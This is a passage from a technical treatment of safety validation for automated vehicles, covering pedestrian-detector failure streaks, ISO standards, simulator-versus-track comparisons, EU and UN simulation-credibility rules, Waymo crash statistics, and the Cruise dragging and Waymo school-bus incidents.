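| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 260 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

A test on unrelated photographs cannot measure r. The team needs video, including enough from the conditions where misses cluster. Averaging over conditions adds to the error. The recall figures for YOLOv12 serve here only as an illustration. If frames are independent, the average miss rate of 35 per cent gives a 0.0025 per cent probability of ten misses in a row. The miss rate of 77 per cent in fog gives 7.6 per cent, about 3,000 times as much.

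Whether ten misses are too many depends on the car. Suppose it processes ten frames a second and starts braking at 7 m/s² when it detects a pedestrian within 27.5 metres. It misses the pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames, and after each miss it has a 90 per cent chance of missing the next frame too.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Misses in a row that cause a collision | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
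| 36 km/h | 7.1 m | 21 | 0.12% |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 10 | 0.39% |
| 65 km/h | 23 m | 3 | 0.81% |
| 72 km/h | 29 m | 0 | 100% |

At 72 km/h the car hits the pedestrian even with a perfect detector, because it starts to brake too late. At 36 km/h it can fail to detect the pedestrian for two seconds and still stop. Lowering the speed from 65 to 36 km/h reduces the probability of a collision by a factor of almost seven without any change to the network.

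Most cars also have a tracker, software that follows objects from frame to frame and predicts where they will be. It can bridge a short gap, so the car keeps braking for a pedestrian whom the detector has lost for a moment. It can also worsen the effect of missed detections. For example, if the tracker accepts a new object only after three detections in a row, it never accepts a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every third frame, and the car does not respond to the pedestrian. A detector that misses the first ten of 30 frames and no others has the same miss rate, but the tracker accepts the pedestrian at the thirteenth frame.

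Sensor fusion, the combination of several sensors, can also either lower or raise the failure rate. Suppose the camera has the 0.39 per cent failure rate from the table and the radar independently misses 5 per cent of pedestrians. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the car fails to brake in about 0.02 per cent of encounters. If both must agree, it fails to brake in about 5.4 per cent, but it also brakes less often for advertisements.

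The detector's stated confidence is a poor guide to when the car should slow down. Mohseni and colleagues note that networks can be wrong with high confidence, both under attack and when conditions differ from the training data. Better uncertainty estimates take longer to compute, and one method for a steering network needed 128 passes through the network for each estimate.

In their falsification experiments of 2017 and 2018, Dreossi et al. and Tuncali et al. tested the whole chain from perception to vehicle behaviour. Some misread images led to collisions, but others did not because the car relied on radar or steered around the obstacle. Herd et al. evaluated YOLOv12 by itself and left combinations of components to future work, so their results for fog do not yet show how often a car would hit someone.

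A team can measure how a detector's failures affect the car's driving by recording when and for how long the detector fails in each situation, then reproducing those failures in a simulation of the tracker, the other sensors and the brakes. An end-to-end network has no missed detections to reproduce, so the tester has to alter the input images while the simulated car drives and check whether the steering and braking change enough to matter.

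### What the standards ask of a learned component

ISO 21448 devotes little space to machine learning. The table of responsibilities in the 2021 draft had no entry for artificial intelligence. ISO added one in the 2022 edition, which puts functional insufficiencies of AI algorithms within the standard's scope. Annex D.2, "Implications for machine learning", was about six pages long in the draft. Like Annex C, it is only informative, so a learned detector has to meet the same binding objectives as any other part of the car.

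ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals with learned components in more detail. It addresses undesired vehicle behaviour that results from output insufficiencies of AI elements, among other causes. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement to issue than a full ISO standard.

The final draft that ISO put to a vote in August 2024 covers the development of an AI system from its requirements to the assurance argument. The requirements topics include defining the range of inputs, restricting output insufficiencies, and choosing metrics and thresholds. For the pedestrian detector, this could mean specifying how low the sun may be and for how many frames in a row the detector may miss a pedestrian. Under the draft, engineers specify, verify, validate and maintain a dataset like any other part of the product. The draft separates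 testing of the component from testing after integration, and has one section on virtual and physical tests and another on the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

In *Embedded Computing Design*, a functional-safety engineer says the main change is a demand for evidence of safe behaviour across a representative range of real conditions, as well as evidence of a sound design process. Neither a recall figure from a convenient collection of pictures nor a high score against pixel attacks would provide that evidence. The expert at UL Solutions would first check whether a metric helps show that the vehicle meets its acceptance criteria, and would look for a different metric if it doesn't. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements or how to choose target values for them, and propose using subjective logic to judge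 whether the evidence satisfies a requirement.

ISO/PAS 8800 may soon change too. In February 2026 it reached stage 90.92, ISO's code for a document that is due for revision.

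## Whether simulated results hold on the road

A simulated failure rate applies to a real car only if the simulator resembles the road closely enough. Researchers can check this by running the same scenario in a simulator and on a track, or in two simulators, and comparing the outcomes.

### Seven simulated tests on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared simulated and road results using a Lincoln running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. They scanned the streets of a test site in Concord, California, and recreated them in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian walks into the road at 1 m/s, hesitates and walks on. They varied the delay before the pedestrian sets off (7 to 15 seconds), the distance walked before the hesitation (4 to 7 metres) and how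 long the hesitation lasts (1 to 3 seconds). A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre, which is 2.1 metres behind its front bumper, came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

They simulated 1,294 random combinations, of which about 2 per cent were unsafe. From these they chose seven for the track: two failures (F), three passes with settings close to those of failures (M), and two passes with settings close only to those of other passes (S). They left out another group of failures that occurred at long delays, because the track equipment could not easily reproduce them. On the track, a motor pulled a dummy across the road, and someone started the motor by hand when a timer ran out. Eight people needed half a day to set up and another half-day for about 25 runs.

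| Test case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

Test cases that failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs (62.5 per cent), including one collision. Test cases that passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 track runs (93.3 per cent). With so few runs, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 24 to 91 per cent for the failures and 68 to almost 100 per cent for the passes. The real uncertainty is larger because repeated runs of the same test case resemble one another.

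The simulator was useful for choosing track tests, because it led the team to real failures within a day. Estimating a failure rate is much harder. Let s be the share of simulated cases that fail, h the share of those that also fail in reality, and m the share of simulated passes that fail in reality. Then

real failure rate = s·h + (1 − s)·m

With the figures above, this is 0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067, or 7.8 per cent. That is almost four times the simulated rate, and more than four-fifths of it comes from cases that passed in the simulator. The 7.8 per cent is not a fair estimate for this car, because Fremont and colleagues chose three of the passing cases for being close to failures. All five runs of the other two passing cases were safe, but five safe runs only limit m to at most 45 per cent.

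In any test of a good car, passes far outnumber failures, so m matters far more than h. If the simulated failure rate is one in a million, m must also be about one in a million for the simulated rate to be roughly right. By the zero-failure rule, showing this directly would mean repeating 3 million simulated passes on the track without a failure. At 25 runs per half-day, that would take more than 160 years.

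A manufacturer can instead count a simulated run as a pass only if the car stays far enough from the pedestrian to allow for the simulator's error. In 6 of the 23 track runs, the car came closer to the pedestrian than in the simulation, by up to 3.9 metres. The five simulated passes exceeded the 2.5-metre minimum by at most 3.45 metres, so a safety margin of 3.9 metres would have disqualified all of them.

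### How much of the difference came from the simulator

Some of the disagreement came from starting the dummy by hand. To separate this effect from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst deviation between two paths in metres or seconds. The simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units and from one another by 1 to 4. Averaged over the whole path, the deviation was 0.9 to 1.4 units between simulation and track, and 0.2 to 0.4 between simulations.

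The simulator used by Fremont and colleagues made consistent errors as well as random ones. For example, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. A proof about simulated paths would carry over to real ones if the Skorokhod distance between them were small enough, but Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was not accurate enough for this.

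They also replayed the track data to find out why the six unsafe runs went wrong. Apollo's planner caused four, typically by alternating between giving way and pulling ahead. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

### The same tests in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is cheaper and allows many more runs. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used the commercial simulators PreScan and Pro-SiVIC to test a system that warns the driver about pedestrians. They used a simple scene with a straight road, one pedestrian crossing from the right, and no buildings or shadows. A search algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them collisions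 or near misses. They counted a scenario as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian.

The two searches found similar numbers of unsafe scenarios, 229 in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator.

| Result in the second simulator | From PreScan to Pro-SiVIC | From Pro-SiVIC to PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios that stayed unsafe | 78 of 229 (34%) | 212 of 236 (90%) |
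| Unsafe scenarios in which the system now detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| Unsafe scenarios that were no longer a near miss | 106 | 24 |
| Safe scenarios that became unsafe | 38 of 171 (22%) | 0 of 164 |

A team using only PreScan would have passed 38 scenarios that failed in Pro-SiVIC. The two sets of results also suggested different causes of failure. Most unsafe PreScan scenarios involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, while the Pro-SiVIC results pointed to the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only finding common to both simulators was that every scenario at 72 km/h or above was unsafe. An engineer could reasonably act on that finding, but should investigate the others before changing the software.

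How closely the simulators agreed also depended on the score. They agreed most on the pedestrian's distance from the system's warning area and least on the time to collision. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and scores that depend less on a simulator's internals. None of these runs involved a real car, so the experiment cannot show which simulator was right.

### When the same test gives different results

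Simulated tests can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail without any change to the software or the test. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of its simulated tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues judged a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, because of bugs and the rendering engine, among other causes. *SimFusion* (2026) cites work by Amini, Nejati and colleagues on how flaky simulators affect driving tests.

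If a test fails in 30 per cent of identical repeats, a single run has a 70 per cent chance of missing the failure, and the team needs nine runs for at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Discarding such tests, as the 2022 study did to build its dataset, is risky in a safety argument. A tiny disturbance can change the result of a scenario close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the discarded tests may include many of the near failures.

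The team's response should depend on what causes the variation. LGSVL always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the variation between Fremont and colleagues' repeated simulations came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. If the software in the real car varies in the same way, the 30 per cent is a failure probability for that scenario and belongs in the estimate. If a rendering bug causes the variation, the figure does not indicate how often the car would fail on the road.

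Combining simulators can help identify reliable results. *Two is Better Than One* (2023), a study of lane-keeping software, prioritized failures on which two simulators agreed and found that the combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a more specific virtual copy of the vehicle, better than either simulator alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) explains that a result two simulators share is less likely to be flaky. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to choose tests for the track but a poor way to decide that a car is safe, since it would have set aside 151 of the 229 unsafe PreScan scenarios in Borg and colleagues' experiment. For a safety argument, a failure in either simulator should count until someone has explained it.

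### Sources of error

In simulation, the sensor model determines what the car's software receives. A simulated lidar may return fewer points from a pedestrian than a real lidar would, and rendered images differ from photographs. Engineers can check the sensor model without driving by placing a dummy at known distances and comparing how often the detector finds the real dummy with how often it finds a simulated one.

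Vehicle dynamics are easier to measure, because a few braking and steering tests on dry, wet and sloping roads supply the main figures. Other road users are harder to model. Even the dummy in Concord could not react as a real pedestrian would. In the collision, the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road. A person might have stepped back or run across, and only recordings of real traffic can show how often people do either.

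Timing errors arise when the driving software runs on a different computer or receives its data late. Pro-SiVIC sent sensor messages every 40 milliseconds, but the warning system missed about a fifth of them, so some gaps lasted 80 milliseconds. At 72 km/h, a car travels 0.8 metres in the extra 40 milliseconds. Borg and colleagues ran each scenario 20 times and used the most common result so that the lost messages would not affect their conclusions.

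Simulator errors can also cancel out. Suppose a real car detects a pedestrian at 27.5 metres and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road. The simulated car detects the pedestrian at 22 metres but brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h, both stop 8.2 metres short of the pedestrian, so the simulator looks accurate. At 60 km/h, the simulated car stops 2.2 metres short and the real one hits the pedestrian. Testers would have found both errors by checking the sensor and the brakes separately.

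These comparisons cannot reveal the effect of anything absent from both the simulation and the real test site. The streets in Concord were freshly paved and clearly marked, so even a perfect match there would have provided no evidence about whether simulated results hold on streets with worn markings.

### Replaying recorded drives

Log replay, the technique behind the virtual road testing described earlier, avoids many errors in rendering and traffic modelling because the new driving software receives real sensor recordings. Under the EU's rules on automated vehicles, this is an open-loop test because the virtual environment does not take the tested system's actions into account. In a closed-loop test, the simulated surroundings respond to the car.

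Replay becomes inaccurate as soon as the new software would drive differently from the recorded car. If the recorded car kept a steady speed and the new software brakes at 3 m/s², the new position is 1.5 metres behind the recorded one after one second and 13.5 metres behind after three, but the camera images still show the view from the recorded position.

Some systems replay the recorded paths of other road users while the tested car moves freely. This can produce false collisions. For example, if the tested car brakes while another car is following 12 metres behind at the same speed, the following car continues along its recorded path and hits it after 2.8 seconds, although a real driver would probably have braked.

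Replay can also hide a collision. Suppose the recorded driver braked for a pedestrian whom the new software fails to detect. The recorded images still show the car slowing down and the pedestrian crossing safely, so a tester who looks only for collisions will miss the failure. The tester also has to check whether the software issued a braking command.

Replay is therefore well suited to counting the decisions that start a dangerous situation. The first unnecessary braking command comes before the car has left the recorded path, so the count can be accurate. Estimating whether the van behind would hit the car requires a closed-loop simulation.

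### Simulators learned from recordings

Neural reconstruction turns a recording into a scene that a simulated car can drive through. The software represents the street as a three-dimensional model, often a neural network or millions of small coloured blobs. It renders the model from the camera's recorded positions, compares the result with the real images, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. It can then render views from a few metres away. The farther the simulated car moves from the recorded path, the more the software has to fill in surfaces that no camera filmed.

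A generative world model is a neural network that predicts the next images from the previous ones and the car's steering and braking. It can invent new scenes and continue them in response to the car's actions. But each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, so errors can accumulate. If each generated pedestrian has a 1 per cent chance of vanishing in each frame, about 63 per cent will have vanished after 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames a second.

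Developers often measure the realism of a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the average squared error over all brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher ratio is better. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 of an image's 600,000 pixels, and the reconstruction erases the pedestrian, changing those pixels by 0.3. The ratio is 38 decibels. If the reconstruction keeps the pedestrian but makes the whole image brighter by 0.05, the ratio is only 26 decibels, so the image without the pedestrian scores much better.

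For generated images that have no real counterpart, developers use measures such as the Fréchet inception distance. A neural network converts real and generated images into lists of features, and the measure compares the averages and spread of the two sets of features. A set of generated images can score well even if it lacks wheelchairs, because wheelchairs hardly affect the average.

A more useful test runs the pedestrian detector on each photograph and its reconstruction and compares the results person by person, because the detector can have the same recall on both sets while missing different people. Suppose it finds 900 of 1,000 people in each set, a recall of 90 per cent. If it misses only 20 people in both, the reconstructions reproduce just a fifth of the 100 misses in the photographs.

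Good agreement between simulated and real results may not reveal a weakness that a learned simulator shares with the learned driving software. If a company trains both on the same recordings and these contain almost no low sun, the software does not learn to handle glare and the simulator does not learn to generate it. The simulated car then passes its "low sun" tests because the images lack the glare that would make it fail. More scenarios from the same simulator would not help. The company needs recordings from other places or vehicles that were not used to train either network, and above all recordings of real failures. Reproducing 45 out of 50 known failures would be better evidence than a high image score, although the 50 include only failures that somebody noticed.

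### What a perfect simulator would leave out

Suppose a simulator has no errors in the scenarios it can represent. Let s be the simulated failure rate, u the share of real encounters containing something that the simulator cannot represent, and q the car's failure rate in those encounters. The real failure rate is

p = (1 − u)·s + u·q

If the car fails in one simulated encounter in a million, u is 0.05 per cent and q is one in 2,000, then the two terms are about 1 and 0.25 failures per million encounters. The simulator would miss 0.25 of the total 1.25, or 20 per cent of the real risk.

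As a car improves in simulation, the simulated rate becomes a less complete measure of its risk, so always adding a quarter to that rate would be the wrong correction. If engineers use the simulator to remove nine-tenths of the failures it can show, the rate of those failures falls to 0.1 per million, while the rate of failures it cannot show stays at 0.25 per million. The simulated rate has then improved tenfold but the real rate only by a factor of 3.6, and the failures the simulator cannot show account for 71 per cent of the remaining risk.

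Without evidence about q, the team has to allow for failure in every unrepresented encounter. The upper bound on p is then s + u, or about 501 failures per million encounters, which is far too high to be useful. To show with 95 per cent confidence that u·q is at most 0.25 per million, the car would have to handle about 6,000 unrepresented encounters without a failure. If 0.05 per cent of encounters are unrepresented, a fleet would meet that many in about 12 million encounters. Engineers could stage them more quickly on a track, but only for situations they know about.

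A manufacturer can also reduce u by narrowing the operational design domain. For example, if the simulator cannot reproduce heavy snow, the manufacturer can exclude heavy snow from the domain and program the car not to drive in it. This works only if the car reliably detects heavy snow.

### How regulators assess a simulator

Part 4 of Annex III to Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how a manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. The assessment covers the tools' capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. It then defines an "envelope" within which the tools may support the case for approval. For example, the envelope might include pedestrians crossing in ordinary daylight but exclude low sun, so simulated passes in low sun would not count.

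The manufacturer has to state its assumptions, the known limitations and the sources of uncertainty. Verification checks whether the software correctly implements its equations and identifies which inputs most affect the results. Validation compares the simulation with reality, using measures such as detection rates, positions and the moment braking starts. The manufacturer may validate sensors, vehicle and environment separately or together, and the wet-road example is a reason to do both.

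The regulation also requires the manufacturer to carry the uncertainty in data, parameters and model structure through to the final result, and to add safety margins where necessary. It suggests comparing different modelling approaches to estimate structural uncertainty, as Borg and colleagues did with their two simulators. For models with random elements, the manufacturer must measure the variance and be able to repeat a run exactly. A simulator with unexplained flaky results would not meet this requirement. Approval authorities may check the documentation and run physical tests.

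Part 4 leaves the accuracy threshold to the manufacturer, who must justify it as acceptable for the test's purpose. It also requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the tools perform "in the same manner" outside the validated range. No finite comparison can guarantee this, as the difference between 50 and 60 km/h in the example shows. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (March 2026) amended other parts of Annex III but not Part 4.

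The United Nations is introducing similar requirements worldwide. Its new rules on automated driving require virtual test tools to meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. An amendment proposed in June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). A separate UN project would extend virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. Uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels were among the points still to be agreed after a workshop in May 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*).

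ISO has published its own method, ISO/PAS 34506:2026, for judging whether a simulator can be trusted. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, dated 5 November 2026, describes it as the first international standard of its kind. Experts from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada led the work. The standard qualifies a simulator at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. Manufacturers can submit the result as evidence under Regulation No. 185, but must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

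Daniel Quirke of Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the standard, welcomed it and said he looked forward to it covering "the latest advances in simulation methods". His remark suggests that learned simulators may need further rules. One useful rule would require manufacturers to disclose how much the simulator's training data overlaps with the driving software's.

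## What vehicles in service reveal

Customers' cars eventually encounter the worn markings, odd posters and sliding ice that a simulator leaves out. Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to define a field monitoring process before release and run it while the car is in operation.

### Checking the estimate made before release

According to Betschinske and colleagues, one purpose of monitoring is to check the residual-risk estimate made at release. Suppose a manufacturer estimated one unjustified braking per 10 million kilometres, and the fleet then records eight in 30 million. If the estimate were right, the fleet would average three over that distance and would record eight or more only about 1.2 per cent of the time. The estimate is probably too low, and engineers have to find out whether the error came from the test routes, the simulator or the exposure figures.

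A single event can also reopen the question of whether the residual risk is acceptable. If a car brakes for a pedestrian painted on the back of a lorry, the scenario becomes known under Clause 10, and the team has to estimate how common such lorries are. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer has to change the function or restrict its use, and then decide again whether the car is fit for release. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, the risk evaluation may need revision whenever monitoring uncovers a new hazard, insufficiency or triggering condition. It may also need revision when an assumption, such as a traffic rule, changes, even if no car has behaved unsafely.

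For higher levels of automation, the standard mentions on-board recorders, which can save the moments around an emergency reaction, an unexpected takeover by the driver, or a minimal risk condition (a stable stopped state the car enters when it cannot continue safely). All three require the car or the driver to detect a problem. A driverless car that fails to detect a pedestrian and passes half a metre away triggers none of these recordings, so the manufacturer also needs to search ordinary recordings or rely on reports from other people.

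### Crash rates of driverless fleets

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, compares the crash rates of the company's driverless taxis with those of human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million kilometres) driven by the taxis up to January 2025. The Waymo crash data come from reports the company must file with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

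Di Lillo and colleagues, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, used liability claims instead in a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles (41 million kilometres) driven by Waymo's cars. There were nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. At the claim rates of human-driven cars, the expected numbers were 78 and 26.

| Study | Outcome | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
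|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87 to 99% |
| Kusano and colleagues | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% | 76 to 98% |
| Kusano and colleagues | All crashes with suspected serious injury or worse | 85% | 39 to 99% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Property damage claims | 88% | 78 to 95% |
| Di Lillo and colleagues | Bodily injury claims | 92% | 72 to 99% |

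The intervals for the claims are calculated from the counts alone, with the human benchmark taken as exact. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports newer figures from Waymo of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians. It also says that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. It gives no intervals for the percentages.

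Minor injuries and property damage are therefore frequent enough to judge, and serious injuries are just becoming so, but deaths are still too rare. NHTSA put the total distance driven by Waymo's fleet at 100 million miles in July 2025, growing by about 2 million a week. At that pace it would have reached about 240 million miles (390 million kilometres) by the end of November 2026. The American average is roughly 0.8 deaths per 100 million kilometres, so human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance. A fleet with exactly the average death rate would have a 42 per cent chance of two or fewer. If Waymo's true rate were half the human one, it would need about 2.6 billion kilometres for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating an improvement at 95 per cent confidence.

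The count also depends on which crashes it includes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into cars waiting at a traffic light, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. This was a fatal crash involving a Waymo, but a different driver in the Waymo's place could not have avoided it. The national average is also a crude benchmark because it includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo had done little or no driverless driving while it accumulated most of these kilometres.

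### Simulated replays of fatal crashes

Before Waymo had driven enough kilometres for such comparisons, it simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), by Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, reconstructs 72 crashes that occurred in and around Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. In some runs, the simulated Waymo replaced the initiator, the driver whose action started the conflict, and in others it replaced the responder.

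| Role of the simulated Waymo | Runs | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle struck the Waymo from behind. Software that obeys speed limits and red lights will not reproduce a crash that began with speeding or running a light, which makes the perfect result for initiators less surprising. By the zero-failure rule, 52 successes are also consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6 per cent among crashes of this kind.

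The later service record agrees with the simulations in direction. Crashes between vehicles at intersections often begin with a driver who fails to give way, and these are the crashes that fell most. But the two studies measured different things. Scanlon and colleagues started from crashes that human drivers had, so their set could not contain a crash that only an automated car would cause. If a is the share of human crashes that the car avoids and n is the number of new crashes it causes, as a share of the human total, then

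crash rate relative to human drivers = (1 − a) + n

A reconstruction estimates a, but the service record gives only the sum of 1 − a and n. Scanlon and colleagues' simulations avoided 84 of 91 crashes, so 1 − a would be about 8 per cent, and an 85 per cent reduction in service would leave n at about 7 per cent. This is only an illustration, because the simulation figure concerns deaths in one Arizona suburb, while the service figure concerns serious injuries in several cities with later software. Even if the figures were comparable, the interval on the service figure would allow n to be anything from zero to about 53 per cent. The service record could have shown that the simulations were badly wrong, for instance if intersection crashes had not fallen, but it is too imprecise to confirm them closely.

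Waymo has applied the same reasoning to one of its own crashes. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) notes that a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, and that NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that in its model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the modelled driver also arrives at 17 mph, the comparison tests only the reaction and cannot show whether a careful driver would already have slowed down outside a school.

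### From near misses to collisions

Extreme value analysis, one of the ten ways of reducing road testing, estimates the crash rate from near misses, which are far more common. It needs a measure of how close each event came to a crash. One candidate is the brake threat number, the deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision divided by the most it can achieve. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the collision.

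The analyst picks a high threshold u and keeps only the events above it. Under fairly general conditions, the amount y by which such events exceed a high threshold follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). When ξ is negative, the distribution has a largest possible value.

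Suppose that in a million kilometres a fleet records 200 events with a brake threat number above 0.5, or one every 5,000 kilometres, and that the fitted σ is 0.05. The table shows the extrapolation from 0.5 to 1.

| Shape ξ | Estimated distance between events that braking cannot prevent |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | Such events never happen |
| 0 | 110 million km |
| 0.1 | 5.1 million km |

With 200 events, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data are consistent with all three rows. The method uses more of the information in the recordings than a count of zero crashes does, but its result depends on a part of the curve with no observations.

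The result also depends on the measure of threat. *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation and Implications for Autonomous Vehicles* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) compared the brake threat number with the time to collision in recorded driving and found that the choice could change the conclusion about safety. For example, a car closing on another at 1 m/s with a gap of 2 metres has two seconds to collision, and so does a car closing at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 metres. The first must brake at 0.25 m/s² to avoid a collision and the second at 5 m/s². The brake threat number divides this by the maximum possible braking, so if the maximum is 7 m/s², the numbers are 0.04 and 0.71. An analysis based on time to collision treats both cases as equally informative, although only the second is an emergency.

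Whichever measure is used, near misses are evidence about crashes only if both come from the same process. A thousand late reactions to cars ahead provide no information about a detector that fails without warning in low sun. Two of the hazards in the cases below did not involve closing in on another road user.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran into her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software's response to a side impact was to pull over, so the car moved again and dragged her about 6 metres.

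The triggering condition was a person lying partly under the car after a frontal impact. One insufficiency was in collision detection, which misidentified the type of impact. Another was in the specification, which let the car drive off after a collision without first locating the pedestrian. Most pedestrian tests measure braking performance, which had little to do with the dragging.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November. In its recall report, the company estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. Its cars had by then driven about 5 million miles without a driver. By that estimate, the chance of at least one such crash in that distance was between 5 and 39 per cent. A test fleet would probably not have had one, but a service driving 100 million miles a year would have had between one and ten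 a year on average.

Cruise's recall report does not show whether engineers had simulated a person under the car before October 2023. Many falsification experiments end each simulated run at impact, and such a run could not have found this failure.

### Stopped school buses

All 50 American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, at least on an undivided two-lane road. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around one. The car had come from a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and passed the extended stop arm. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. By that explanation, the triggering condition was the angle of approach, and the insufficiency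 was the software's failure to treat a school bus with hidden signals as possibly unloading.

Waymo found a different cause for a series of later events, mostly known from Austin, Texas. Its cars already had features to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes wrongly classified itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo's federally required *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case, which field monitoring found, to 22 September, about a week after wide deployment of the release. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and traced the cause. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and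 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The insufficiency here was a wrong order of priorities, which caused this behaviour only once the prediction changed. The fleet drove roughly 3.2 million kilometres a week, so it covered about 27 million between mid-September and mid-November, or 2.3 million per citation. At that rate, a test fleet covering 2 million kilometres with the new software would have had about a 42 per cent chance of recording no such incident. Requiring every release to pass a simulated school-bus test would have been a much quicker check, provided that the simulation reproduced the mistaken prediction.

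Waymo does not mention simulation in the recall report. It writes that it deployed the correction after "successful validation" but does not give the method. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for every test and simulation related to the behaviour, with the start date of each. A complete answer would show whether Waymo had simulated the situation before August.

The correction did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), do not explain the wrong answer. The insufficiency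 now included the procedure for consulting a person. A simulation would need to model how often assistants make mistakes to reproduce it, and a test of the driving software alone would leave it out.

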